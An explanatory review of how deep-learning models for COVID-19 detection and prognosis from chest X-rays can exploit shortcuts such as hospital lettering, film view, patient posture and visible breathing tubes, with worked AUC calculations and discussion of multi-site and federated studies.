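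They tested posture in the same way. The shoulders tended to reach the top edge in positive films and sat slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the collarbones and shoulders of a negative film into its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced when moved to the same place. These figures come from individual films, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to lettering and posture but do not measure the average effect across patients.

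DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or to tell AP from PA films, worked well at other hospitals. A detection network could therefore use either feature as a shortcut and keep its accuracy on external films. The team reasoned that half of the performance came from shortcuts that failed at new hospitals and some of the rest from shortcuts that still worked there, so only a minority reflected the disease itself. This conclusion is less secure than the finding that the networks used shortcuts at all, because it attributes the whole fall in performance to shortcuts and the team did not measure how much of the rest came from sex, view or posture.

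There is also some evidence that detection models can respond to disease. Maguolo and Nanni describe a Spanish study designed to keep its network from learning the features of particular sources. The network was correct for 97% of severe cases, 88% of moderate ones and 66% of mild ones, and it could not detect infected patients without symptoms. A network that relied on hospital lettering would show this gradient only if the lettering also varied with severity, though one that relied on posture could show it more easily.

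DeGrave and colleagues suggested remedies that included changing the label, for example to a numerical score of how much disease the X-ray shows. They cited Li and colleagues' study of the PXS score.

### The Cambridge review

Most early papers on these models, for both detection and prognosis, had weaknesses that would let shortcuts go unnoticed. The largest survey of them was *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), from the AIX-COVNET collaboration led from the University of Cambridge. The team searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that introduced a machine-learning model for COVID-19 using chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 records, of which 415 looked relevant from the title or abstract.

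In the 2021 journal version, the team reviewed 62 of these papers in detail, after excluding those that were off topic or too poorly documented to reproduce. They judged 55 of the 62 at high risk of bias in at least one respect and could not rule out bias in the other seven. They concluded that none of the models was ready for clinical use. (The preprint's totals are 61 and 54 because it includes one fewer CT study.) Nineteen of the 62 papers concerned prognosis, and only four of those used chest X-rays. The review is therefore strong evidence about the standard of research in the first months of the pandemic, but it covers very few prognostic chest X-ray models.

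A paper can also have a high risk of bias without its model using a shortcut. The reviewers used a checklist called PROBAST, which covers the choice of patients, the inputs to the model, the definition of the outcome and the analysis. A paper could rate poorly for having too few patients or no proper test set, even if its model responded only to the lungs. Some of the faults do encourage shortcuts, however. In a mistake specific to detection, sixteen papers used a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five as a comparison group, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

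Weak testing affects both kinds of model. According to Roberts and colleagues, 29 of the 37 deep-learning papers had no external validation. Only 13 papers in the whole review claimed to have any, and in one of those the researchers had unknowingly tested the model on images from its own training data. The published version adds a warning, directly relevant to prognosis, that algorithms might associate severe disease with "the view that has been used to acquire that CXR" (chest X-ray), and gives AP films as an example. The main text advises researchers to watch for this but describes no experiment that tests it.

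### The lying-down model and the hospital fonts

Two well-known claims about specific shortcuts go back to a July 2021 article in MIT Technology Review, *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid*. One is about a model that Derek Driggs's group at Cambridge trained on a mix of scans from patients lying down and patients standing up. Those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, and the model learned to predict serious illness from the patient's position.

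This would be the most direct example of a shortcut in a model of severity or outcome, but it is poorly documented. The article omits the name of the dataset, the number of patients, how the group discovered the shortcut and how much it affected accuracy. Driggs was a leading author of the review and of a 2021 radiology journal editorial on its lessons, but neither the editorial nor the main text of the review reports the experiment.

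Later presentations by members of the collaboration also rely on evidence from other groups. In *Automated Quality Control of Chest X-Rays*, Selby (2022) cites DeGrave and colleagues on shortcut learning. A conference poster by Selby, Breger and colleagues (2025) lists several studies of shortcuts, all by other groups.

The documented evidence is therefore two sentences by a journalist who had interviewed Driggs, along with the review's warning about AP films, which describes a very similar mechanism. The experiment may well have happened as described, since it is plausible and the group had the expertise to notice such a mistake. But without published details, nobody can judge how much of the model's accuracy came from posture, and the claim should not be given as much weight as a published result.

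The other claim is that some models picked up the fonts hospitals used to label their scans, so that fonts from hospitals with more serious caseloads became predictors of "covid risk". MIT Technology Review names no study for this. The nearest published evidence is an experiment in which DeGrave and colleagues, citing earlier work by Zech and colleagues on text in films and pneumonia detection, swapped text markers between films. The lettering mattered there because positive and negative films came from different repositories, and the experiment did not compare hospitals with more and less serious cases. "Covid risk" could also mean either the risk of having the disease or the risk of becoming seriously ill, and people who repeat the claim as evidence about prognosis assume the second meaning.

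The article also describes the Cambridge review as examining 415 tools, but 415 is the number of papers that passed the first screening, and the team then set many of those aside. The article's remarks on incorporation bias are better supported, since the University of Cambridge's *Elevator Pitch* presents this bias as a finding of the review. It arises when the labels are not independent of the model's inputs, for instance when a radiologist uses a scan to decide whether a patient has COVID-19 and the model is then trained on the same scan.

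### From detection to prognosis

Some of the evidence from detection models applies almost unchanged to prognosis models, because a network can recognise lettering, view and posture whatever it has to predict. *Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models* (2023) reports that a DenseNet-121 trained on 14 findings distinguished AP from PA films better than it recognised any of the findings, although it was not trained to recognise the view. Shamout and colleagues used the same network design in their silent trial of a prognosis model in New York. Both kinds of model are also trained in the same way.

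The near-perfect link between source and label does not carry over, so recognising the hospital helps a prognosis model only as far as outcomes differ between hospitals. It is possible to calculate how far they would have to differ. Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of patients and that 20% deteriorate overall, with a rate of a at one hospital and 0.4 − a at the other. A model that predicts "yes" for every film from the first hospital has

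true positive rate = a / 0.4

false positive rate = (1 − a) / 1.6

AUC = 0.5 + [a / 0.4 − (1 − a) / 1.6] / 2

To match the New York image network's AUC of 0.738 for deterioration within 96 hours, a model that recognised only the hospital would need about 35% of patients to deteriorate at one hospital and 5% at the other. A specialist centre and a small community hospital might differ that much, but such a gap would be surprising among emergency patients within one hospital system, which is where the New York team tested its network. Recognising the hospital is therefore unlikely to explain all of that network's accuracy.

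The hospital could still explain some of the models' accuracy, and the machine may be a better clue. If staff use a mobile unit for the sickest patients and a fixed unit for those who can walk, outcomes could differ between the two groups at least as much as between the hospitals in the calculation. Dack and Dai found that fine texture identifies the source of a film, so a network might tell such machines apart even with no lettering in view.

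Dataset II's positive films all came from one repository and its negative films all came from another. The hospitals were more alike than in Dataset I, but source and label were just as tightly linked, so the experiment does not show that shortcuts persist in well-matched data. This limits its use as evidence against prognosis models, because hospitals in a prognosis dataset supply both kinds of patient, and the experiment did not test how much a network would rely on the source under that condition.

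Some clues in the detection studies were also specific to their data. Arrows and tight cropping came from films copied from scientific papers, which a hospital's own archive would not normally contain. Developers who build severity or prognosis models from public collections may encounter the same clues. Lara, Berger and Raju (2025), in *Diagnosing COVID-19 Severity from Chest X-Ray Images Using ViT and CNN Architectures*, merged three sources into one large severity dataset. This gives a network more examples, but the network could use an image's source as a shortcut if average severity differs between the sources.

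The looser link also makes site shortcuts easier to test for in prognosis models. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, told the Allen School that the usual methods for reducing the association between source and label fail when that association is perfect. No hospital in such a dataset has both positive and negative patients to compare. In a prognosis dataset, researchers can calculate the AUC separately for each hospital. A network that used only the hospital's typeface would give all of that hospital's patients the same risk, so its AUC there would be 0.5. This test would not detect a network that relied on view or posture, which vary with illness within almost any hospital.

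## Posture, view and breathing tubes as errors or as clinical information

The third explanation of the models' accuracy is that the view is clinical information, because staff usually order AP films for patients too ill to stand. Its main argument is that a prediction needs only an association that holds, whatever the cause. By this reasoning, the model in the MIT Technology Review article, which predicted serious illness from whether a patient was lying down, was using a clinical sign. The argument works where staff choose the view according to how ill the patient is, but not where a hospital rule decides it, as infection-control rules often did in 2020. Even a valid sign is of little use to a doctor who already knows that the patient cannot stand. Breathing tubes are harder to defend as clinical information because they can reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

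### How posture comes to predict an outcome

In *Initial chest radiographs and artificial intelligence (AI) predict clinical outcomes*, a prognosis study of 697 Italian patients, those who could stand had PA films, as is usual, and the rest had portable AP films while sitting up or lying on their backs. Exhaustion, confusion or low blood pressure can keep a patient in bed without changing how the lungs look, so the view may carry information that even a perfect reading of the lungs would miss.

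Whether a model can use that information depends on what put the feature on the film.

| Causal path | Usable when | Redundant when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness decides posture | The new hospital chooses the view on the same grounds | The user already knows that the patient cannot stand | The new hospital has a different threshold for bedside films |
| Hospital policy decides posture | The policy itself follows risk, such as bedside films on a high-risk ward | The record already names the ward | The policy changes, or the model moves to a hospital with another policy |
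| Illness leads to a breathing tube | The outcome comes after the tube, such as death among patients on ventilators | The record already shows the intubation | The outcome is the intubation itself |

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 COVID-19 patients. Radiographers take AP films of 500, of whom 200 (40%) deteriorate, and PA films of the other 500, of whom 50 (10%) deteriorate. A model that recognises only the view gives the first group a risk of 40% and the second a risk of 10%, so its calibration is perfect. The higher risk goes to 200 of the 250 patients who deteriorate (a true positive rate of 0.80) and to 300 of the 750 who do not (a false positive rate of 0.40). Therefore

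AUC = 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.70

That is not far below the 0.738 that the image network of Shamout and colleagues reached in New York.

At a second hospital, radiographers take AP films of everyone, and 25% of patients deteriorate, the same proportion as at the first. The model gives every patient a risk of 40%, so its AUC is 0.5, and it predicts 400 deteriorations per 1,000 patients when only 250 occur. This could happen even if patients were equally ill at both hospitals and only the rule for taking films differed.

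Many hospitals would fall between these extremes. If the second hospital has the same mix of patients but takes bedside films of a share f of those who could stand, then

AUC = 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − f)

Taking bedside films of half the patients who could stand would lower the AUC to 0.60.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Knowing the view multiplies the odds of deterioration by the frequency of that view among patients who deteriorate, divided by its frequency among those who do not. At the first hospital, the multiplier for an AP film is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2, which raises the odds from 1:3 (25%) to 2:3 (40%). At the second, it is 1 / 1 = 1, so an AP film does not change the estimated risk.

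Applying the multiplier can do harm when the feature is redundant. A doctor at the first hospital who sees that a patient cannot stand may already put the risk at 40%. If she treats the model's warning as independent evidence and doubles the odds from 2:3 to 4:3, she counts the same fact twice and her estimate rises to 57%. A bed manager who has never seen the patient would not make this error and might find the model useful.

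### Bedside films for infection control

During the pandemic, hospitals used portable X-ray machines to limit the spread of infection as well as to image patients who were too ill to move. Staff could disinfect the machines easily and keep them on COVID-19 wards, so infected patients did not have to travel through the building. *Escalation and de-escalation of the radiology response to COVID-19* reports that King's College Hospital in London switched all inpatient chest X-rays to portable machines. Among those inpatients, a portable radiograph no longer showed that the patient was too ill to go to the radiology department.

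*Time series analysis of the demand for COVID-19 related chest imaging* reports that mobile units at another hospital took 442 (94%) of the 469 chest X-rays for suspected or confirmed COVID-19 during the first wave. They took 307 of the 308 inpatient films and 135 of the 161 outpatient films. Recognising that a film came from a mobile unit would therefore have given a network very little information about a patient's risk at that hospital.

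The change was larger in some places than in others. *Are We Overdoing It?*, which counts examinations of all patients, not only those with COVID-19, reports that bedside X-rays rose from 13.7 per 1,000 patients in 2019 to 16.4 in 2020. The rate had already been 17 in 2017, so 2020 was not unusual. A model that relied on portable machines could therefore have been used under very different conditions at different hospitals, and at the same hospital before and after a policy change.

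It is hard to find out how many films came from portable machines. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) describes a British collection of films from patients who had a COVID-19 test, including those who tested negative. The team expected more portable films among the positive patients because of infection control. They found the word "portable" in the image files of 1.4% of X-ray studies of positive patients and 0.9% of those of negative patients. Operators had probably often left the label out, so the team then counted as portable every study from the eight machine models that had the label at least once. The shares rose to 14.3% for positive patients and 16.7% for negative ones, which reversed the difference. Cushnan and colleagues thought that even these figures might be too low.

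Another study supports their view. Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, sorted 16,932 frontal films from the same database by view and found that 71% were AP. The two teams counted somewhat different sets of films, and hospitals can take AP films with fixed machines. But AP films of sick patients mostly come from portable machines, so the gap between 71% AP and about 15% labelled portable suggests that the files often fail to record the use of a portable machine. Adjusting for the "portable" label would then correct for only part of the effect, and a network could still recognise the machine from the image.

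### Accuracy within a single view

A simple way to find out how much a prognosis model owes to the view is to calculate its AUC separately for AP and PA films. A model that recognised only the view would score 0.5 in each group. The overall AUC can hide this, as the example of the 1,000 patients shows. Pairing each of the 250 patients who deteriorate with each of the 750 who do not gives 187,500 pairs. In 44% of them, both patients have the same view. In 48%, the patient who deteriorates has the AP film and the other has the PA film, and in the remaining 8% it is the other way round. If a model always ranks AP films above PA films, then

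overall AUC = 0.48 + 0.44 × (AUC within a view)

A within-view AUC of 0.65 would give an overall AUC of 0.77. The overall figure would look good in an abstract, but the model would be only modestly useful for choosing between two patients who are both in bed.

No prognosis study appears to have published this breakdown for a group with both views. *Predicting intensive care need for COVID-19 patients using deep learning* (Li, Drukker and colleagues, 2023), a large study from the University of Chicago, could have done so. The team (a different one from the Boston group behind the PXS score) had 8,357 films from 5,046 patients and excluded any film taken after intubation or admission to intensive care. Their network predicted either event with an AUC of 0.78 for the next 24 hours and 0.76 for the next 96. Of the 1,048 patients in the test set, 164 needed intensive care within 96 hours of their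 first film, 147 of them within the first 24 hours. Many were probably already very ill when they were X-rayed, so posture may have been a strong clue.

Aslani and colleagues trained a network to detect COVID-19 and obtained an AUC of 0.75 with both views, 0.81 with AP films alone and 0.81 with PA films alone. If much of the network's accuracy had come from differences between the views, using only one view should have lowered the AUC, but it rose.

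This is only mild reassurance about prognosis models. Posture is much less closely tied to infection than to imminent deterioration, so recognising the view helps a detection model less. The database also offered another shortcut. According to Cushnan and colleagues, one site in the East of England supplied 1,862 of the 4,332 negative patients, and one in the Midlands supplied 1,511 of the 3,168 positive ones. A network could have used differences between those two sites even among images taken in the same view.

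A network's errors can also show whether it treats the view as a sign of disease. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), which does not concern COVID-19, examined networks that recognise findings on chest X-rays. For some findings, AP films were among the hardest to classify when the patient was healthy and among the easiest when the patient had the disease. A network that tended to predict disease on AP films would produce this pattern. A prognosis model with the same tendency would raise false alarms for bedridden patients who recover, and give low scores to patients who walk in, stand for a PA film and then get worse. Doctors would most want a warning about the second group, but in the example the view-only model gives its lower risk to all 50 of them.

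The view can cause errors even when a model doesn't use it as a shortcut, because the training data may have included few or no films of that view. *Application of an Artificial Intelligence Trilogy to Accelerate Processing of Suspected Patients* describes a pneumonia-detection model trained only on PA films. On public films of COVID-19 pneumonia, the model detected 55 of 59 cases in PA views but only 5 of 11 in AP views. In *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021), also a detection study, the model's errors were more strongly linked to the view than to any other attribute the team examined, and the error rate was higher on AP films. The team noted that AP films vary more in appearance and in the patient's position. In *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-Ray Images*, by contrast, a smaller share of the detection model's COVID-19 predictions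 were correct on PA films than on AP films, probably because its training data included few PA films of the disease.

Some developers avoid the problem by using a single view. *Application of deep learning methods*, a 2026 pneumonia-detection study, used only PA films of standing patients. That is reasonable for detection, but for prognosis it would exclude 200 of the 250 patients who deteriorate in the example. Training on AP films alone would keep those patients, but the model would not be useful for patients well enough to stand.

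### Breathing tubes as leakage

Leakage means that the input to a model contains the answer. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, warn that a model meant to classify severity could learn to recognise the cables and tubes of intensive care instead of the disease. Such a model would do well in testing but be useless on the ward, because it would identify patients who already have breathing tubes rather than predict who will need them.

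*COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) describes the public repository that supplied the positive films for most early detection models. By September 2020 it had 679 frontal films of 412 people from 26 countries, many with notes on whether the patient went to intensive care, needed a breathing tube or survived. The team warned about leakage, because a visible tube could confound predictions of intubation or intensive care. They also warned about films of patients lying down, because a naive model could mistake the changed appearance of the chest for a sign that the patient needed intubation.

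Their own counts show how serious the problem could be. Among films with intensive care status recorded, 147 of 164 AP films (90%), including those taken lying down, came from patients who went to intensive care at some point, compared with only 53 of 120 PA films (44%). A rule that predicted intensive care for every AP film would have a true positive rate of 0.74 and a false positive rate of 0.20, giving an AUC of 0.77. The counts include some patients with other kinds of pneumonia, and many of the films were probably taken in intensive care, so part of this link reflects the effect of admission on posture.

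Cohen and colleagues removed films of patients already in intensive care before predicting admission to it, and films with a visible tube before predicting intubation. They also excluded films taken with the patient lying down and used only those from the first eight days of illness or hospital stay. This left few films, with only 17 of patients who were admitted to intensive care and 27 of patients who were not for the admission prediction.

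With these films, the team fitted a simple regression to the outputs of a network that recognises 18 findings, and tested it on films from sources that had supplied no training data. The AUC for intensive care was 0.81, but it fell to 0.55 when the regression used just the four findings most typical of pneumonia, and to 0.42 with lung opacity alone. Cohen and colleagues concluded that features unrelated to pneumonia might predict intensive care. The view is plausibly one such feature, since ordinary AP films were still in the data and two of the 18 findings concern the size of the heart and the centre of the chest. An AP film makes the heart look bigger, and Yayan found that AP films in ChestX-ray14 were also more likely to carry the label for an enlarged heart. With 44 films, however, much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.55 could be due to chance. Intubation was harder to predict, with an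 AUC of 0.61 at best, and survival harder still, at 0.55.

### Tubes that the records missed

Excluding patients with breathing tubes works only if the records are accurate. In *COVID-19 Prognosis via Self-Supervised Representation Learning and Multi-Image Prediction*, Sriram, Muckley and colleagues (2021) at Facebook AI Research and New York University found that some of their records were wrong. They used an enlarged version of the New York data, with 26,838 films from 4,914 patients, to test whether self-supervised pre-training and using a sequence of films instead of a single one would improve predictions.

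Their pre-training was self-supervised, which means that it used no labels. A program makes two altered copies of a film by cropping, flipping, blurring and adding noise. Two networks convert the copies into lists of numbers, q and k₊. The loss is

loss = −ln [ e^(q·k₊/τ) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

where the sum runs over a store of about 65,000 lists from earlier films as well as the matching one, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates close matches from distant ones. The loss falls as q becomes more similar to k₊ and less similar to the rest, so the network learns whatever distinguishes one film from another. The films came from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection that predates the pandemic, and in some versions from CheXpert as well. Nothing in the formula favours the lungs over the view, the machine or the tubes, although random cropping makes lettering at the edge a less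 dependable clue.

The team then fine-tuned the network to predict intubation, admission to intensive care or death. For the sequence model, they added a transformer, a type of network that weighs the items in a sequence against one another. It received each film from the previous 15 days and the number of hours between that film and the latest one. During training, the team randomly dropped some earlier films so that the model would not depend on having all of them.

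| Test data | Model or reader | AUC, 24 hours | AUC, 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 emergency department films | Single film, no pre-training | 0.616 | 0.667 |
| 770 emergency department films | Single film, pre-training with labels | 0.672 | 0.703 |
| 770 emergency department films | Single film, self-supervised pre-training | 0.691 | 0.742 |
| 2,205 emergency and ward films | Single film, self-supervised pre-training | 0.747 | 0.768 |
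| 2,205 emergency and ward films | Sequence of films | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| 200 sequences | Sequence of films | 0.785 | 0.790 |
| 200 sequences | Radiologist A | 0.786 | 0.739 |
| 200 sequences | Radiologist B | 0.789 | 0.751 |

Self-supervised pre-training brought the single-film model level with the network of Shamout and colleagues on the same test patients. On the same films, the sequence model raised the 96-hour AUC from 0.768 to 0.786. The difference between the abstract's figures, 0.742 and 0.786, is larger because they come from different test sets. The sequence model did best at predicting death within 96 hours, with an AUC of 0.848.

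A sequence of films may improve the predictions because it shows the lungs getting worse, and radiologists use earlier films in the same way. But staff also take more films of patients they are worried about. Since the model received the time of every film, it could have learned from how often staff ordered them. Like posture, that frequency would be real clinical information that staff already had.

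In the reader study, two chest radiologists estimated the risk from 200 sequences without other information. They did as well as the model at 24 hours. The model did somewhat better at 96 hours, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The radiologists tended to be better at predicting intubation, and the model at predicting intensive care admission and death.

The radiologists also noted any support devices related to intubation. Some patients with these devices should not have been in the data. The team found that their electronic records either listed no intubation or gave it a later time than the X-ray. Similar X-rays were probably in the training data too, so the team let the radiologists predict a bad outcome whenever they saw a device, because the model had the same information.

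Sriram and colleagues do not say how many films were affected, or what the AUC would be without them. It is possible to estimate how many it would take to matter. Let t be the share of films labelled as preceding an event that already show a tube. If the model ranks all of these at the top, and no film with the opposite label shows a tube, then

measured AUC = t + (1 − t) × (AUC for the remaining films)

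A model with a true AUC of 0.75 would appear to score 0.786 if the share t were about 14%. A share of 2% would add only 0.005. Patients whose records never mentioned the intubation could have the opposite effect, because films showing a tube but labeled "no event" would train the model to associate tubes with lower risk. The error was probably less common in the single-film tests, which used only emergency department films, than in the sequence tests, which also used films from the wards.

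The team also predicted whether a patient would soon need more oxygen than a nasal tube can deliver. The AUC was 0.765 for the next 24 hours and lower for longer periods. For this task they kept X-rays taken after an intubation or another adverse event, so visible devices could have helped the model here too.

### Patients already in intensive care

Nearly all patients in intensive care have bedside films, so recognising an AP view does little to help a model predict which of them will die. Recognising a breathing tube does not help either if every patient in the study needs one. A model that still predicts death better than chance in such a study must be using other information.

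The best evidence comes from Gourdeau, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning of chest X-rays can predict mechanical ventilation outcome*. They studied the same 161 Quebec adults as in their work on changes between films. The patients were at five hospitals and all went on a ventilator between March 2020 and February 2021; 53 died and 108 went home. The study tested whether a film taken before intubation could predict who would survive after being intubated, which might matter if a hospital ran short of ventilators.

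Because there were so few patients, the team kept the model small. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, then used it with its weights unchanged to extract 1,024 features from each COVID-19 film. A program altered every film slightly in 100 ways, discarded features that changed too much, and ranked the rest by their link with the outcome. The final model used two of these features. The team trained it on 278 films from half of the patients, taken before and after intubation, and tested it on 184 films from the other half, taken before or at intubation.

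The image model's AUC was 0.88 in cross-validation on the training patients but 0.70 on the test patients. Gourdeau and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, so 0.70 is the figure to rely on. A score based on age, sex and other illnesses reached 0.66, and combining it with the image raised the AUC to 0.74. The published confidence interval for the image model, 0.694 to 0.707, is much too narrow to describe its performance on new patients. As the team acknowledge, it leaves out the uncertainty due to which patients happened to be in the test set. Only 39 of the test films came from patients who died.

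Even so, the view does not easily explain an AUC of 0.70, since the team describes these as bedside films. The task is also harder than predicting deterioration in an emergency department, because all the patients were severely ill and their films looked more alike. The model did better on films that a radiology trainee had rated high quality (0.78) than on the others (0.70), which would be expected if it depended on fine detail in the chest.

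The result does not rule out that the model used posture. Patients can sit up or lie flat for an AP film, and staff may choose the position according to how ill the patient is. Besides the breathing tube, lines and leads also vary with treatment. Because patients from all five hospitals were in both the training and test data, the model could also have used differences between hospitals in equipment and survival.

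Duanmu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning of longitudinal chest X-ray and clinical variables*, followed 186 patients at one hospital, 76 of whom died, through their first five days on a ventilator. All the films were portable radiographs. A convolutional network processed each day's film, and a second network, designed for sequential data, combined the results across days. Using films alone, the AUC for death in hospital was 0.67 with the first day's film, 0.70 with the fifth day's and 0.80 with all five. Clinical data from the five days, including vital signs and blood tests, gave 0.83, and films and clinical data together gave 0.87.

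Since the view and the breathing tube were the same for everyone, the improvement over five days suggests that the model followed a real change in the patients. That change may have been the pneumonia clearing or spreading, but the model could also have detected new drains and lines, which would appear as a patient got worse. The figures are imprecise. In cross-validation, with about 37 patients in each test group, the AUC for the first day's film had a standard deviation of 0.18 between groups. For images alone, the difference between one film and five was not statistically significant. The study also left out anyone with fewer than five days of data, including patients who died or came off the ventilator quickly, and it had no patients from another hospital.

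A smaller prognosis study was limited by its few deaths. In *Prediction of COVID‐19 patients in danger of death using radiomic features*, Nakashima, Uchiyama and colleagues (2022) used only portable radiographs, from 100 patients in a public collection, ten of whom had died. After suppressing the bones in each image, they calculated 620 candidate measurements of brightness, shape and texture for the model. With 62 candidates for every death, some would by chance separate the patients who died from the survivors, even though all of the films were portable.

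## Whether accuracy holds at other hospitals

A prognosis model that relies on the lettering on one hospital's images, or on its X-ray machines, should be less accurate at a hospital where these differ. In one project across 20 institutes, models trained at a single site lost much of their accuracy elsewhere, but small training sets could explain that. Among detection models, the loss in accuracy has ranged from almost none in other states and countries to a large one on new patients at the same hospital. These results don't establish which features the models use, because accuracy can fall for reasons other than a shortcut, and some shortcuts may still work at a new hospital.

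### How pooling hospitals raises the AUC

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 patients, and 30% die at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B. As in the earlier typeface example, a model that recognises only the hospital has an AUC of 0.66 across all 2,000 patients but 0.5 within either hospital, so it cannot help a doctor at Hospital A tell which of her patients is in most danger.

Pooling also flatters a model that can read the lungs a little. The effect is the same as that of mixing AP and PA films. Of all the pairs of a patient who dies and one who survives, 47% come from the same hospital, and in 42% the patient who dies is from A and the survivor is from B. If the model always ranks A's patients above B's, then

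pooled AUC = 0.42 + 0.47 × (AUC within a hospital)

A model with an AUC of 0.65 inside each hospital would therefore score 0.73 on the pooled patients.

A model can show a gap between the two figures without using a shortcut. If hospital A's patients die more often because their lungs are worse, a model that bases its predictions on the lungs will correctly rank most of them above hospital B's patients. But the AUC within a hospital is the one that matters to a doctor choosing between patients on her own ward, so studies that pool hospitals should also report the AUC for each site.

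### Pneumonia detection before the pandemic

Concern about this problem predates COVID-19. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Their networks detected signs of pneumonia but did not predict outcomes. They also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from.

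| Hospital system | Films | Share with pneumonia | Test films whose source the network identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH that ranking films from the two by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on films from both reached 0.931 on the pooled test films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films. Networks trained on films from just one hospital did about as well on that hospital's films (0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH).

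At Indiana, which supplied no training films, the joint network's AUC was 0.815. This is slightly higher than its AUC within either of the hospitals it was trained on, so most of the apparent loss of accuracy from the pooled AUC of 0.931 comes from inflation in the pooled figure. The joint network also did better at Indiana than the two single-hospital networks, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Training on several hospitals may therefore help a network at new ones, although Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

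Zech and colleagues tested whether a network uses an X-ray's source hospital to predict pneumonia when it can. They built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on pooled test films | AUC at Indiana |
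|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in rates grew, the networks did better on the pooled films and worse at Indiana. This is strong evidence that networks use the hospital to predict the label when it helps, because the team had kept the groups alike in other respects. The gains on the pooled films are far too large to be due to chance. The losses at Indiana are less certain because the confidence intervals for the five networks overlap.

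Outcomes in a prognosis dataset would rarely differ ninefold between hospitals, as pneumonia did in the second row, but a smaller difference can be almost as useful to a network. A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.71 in the group with pneumonia rates of 9% and 1%, and 0.66 in the example with death rates of 30% and 10%.

Reporting the AUC for each hospital does not remove the problem entirely, because departments within a hospital can differ too. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test radiographs from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose films the archive stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive lettering. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.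 Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the department as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

The same could happen in prognosis. The single-film model of Sriram and colleagues did slightly better on a test set that included ward films than on emergency films alone. The model could have done better by recognising which department a film came from, though the ward patients may have been easier to rank.

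### Prognosis models at many hospitals

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* describes EXAM, a project in which 20 institutes together trained one model to predict a patient's future need for oxygen from vital signs, blood tests and a chest X-ray. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and shares only the resulting weights. A central server averages the weights and sends them back for another round, so no patient's data leave the hospital.

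EXAM's average AUC was above 0.92, which was 16% higher than the average for models trained at a single site. Its "generalisability", meaning its performance on other sites' patients, was 38% higher than theirs. If both percentages refer to the same average of 0.92, the single-site models had an AUC of about 0.79 on patients from their own site and about 0.67 on patients from other sites, a loss of about two fifths of their performance above chance.

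Shortcuts could cause a loss of that size, but so could too little training data. The supplement to the published version, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site, and 11 of the 20 sites had fewer than 500. A network trained on so few cases will fit chance patterns whether or not its images contain shortcuts.

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared federated training with training at one hospital, using data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals and much simpler models than an image network. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a small neural network, 0.053 for a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and 0.002 for logistic regression. The large gains were concentrated in hospitals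 with fewer than 500 patients. Much of EXAM's advantage over single-site models could also come from sites with few patients.

EXAM is also not strictly a prognosis model, because most of its patients did not have COVID-19. The figures in the supplement add up to 5,172 positive tests among 16,148 cases, or 32%. The share was 4.9% at one site and 100% at six others. The need for oxygen probably varied widely between sites too, so pooling the sites could easily have inflated the AUC. Averaging the sites' individual AUCs avoids this.

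At the largest hospital not involved in training, EXAM identified 95.0% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours, and correctly classed 88.2% of the others as lower risk. This is a good result for the whole system, but it gives little evidence of how much the X-ray contributed, since the model also used patients' vital signs and blood tests.

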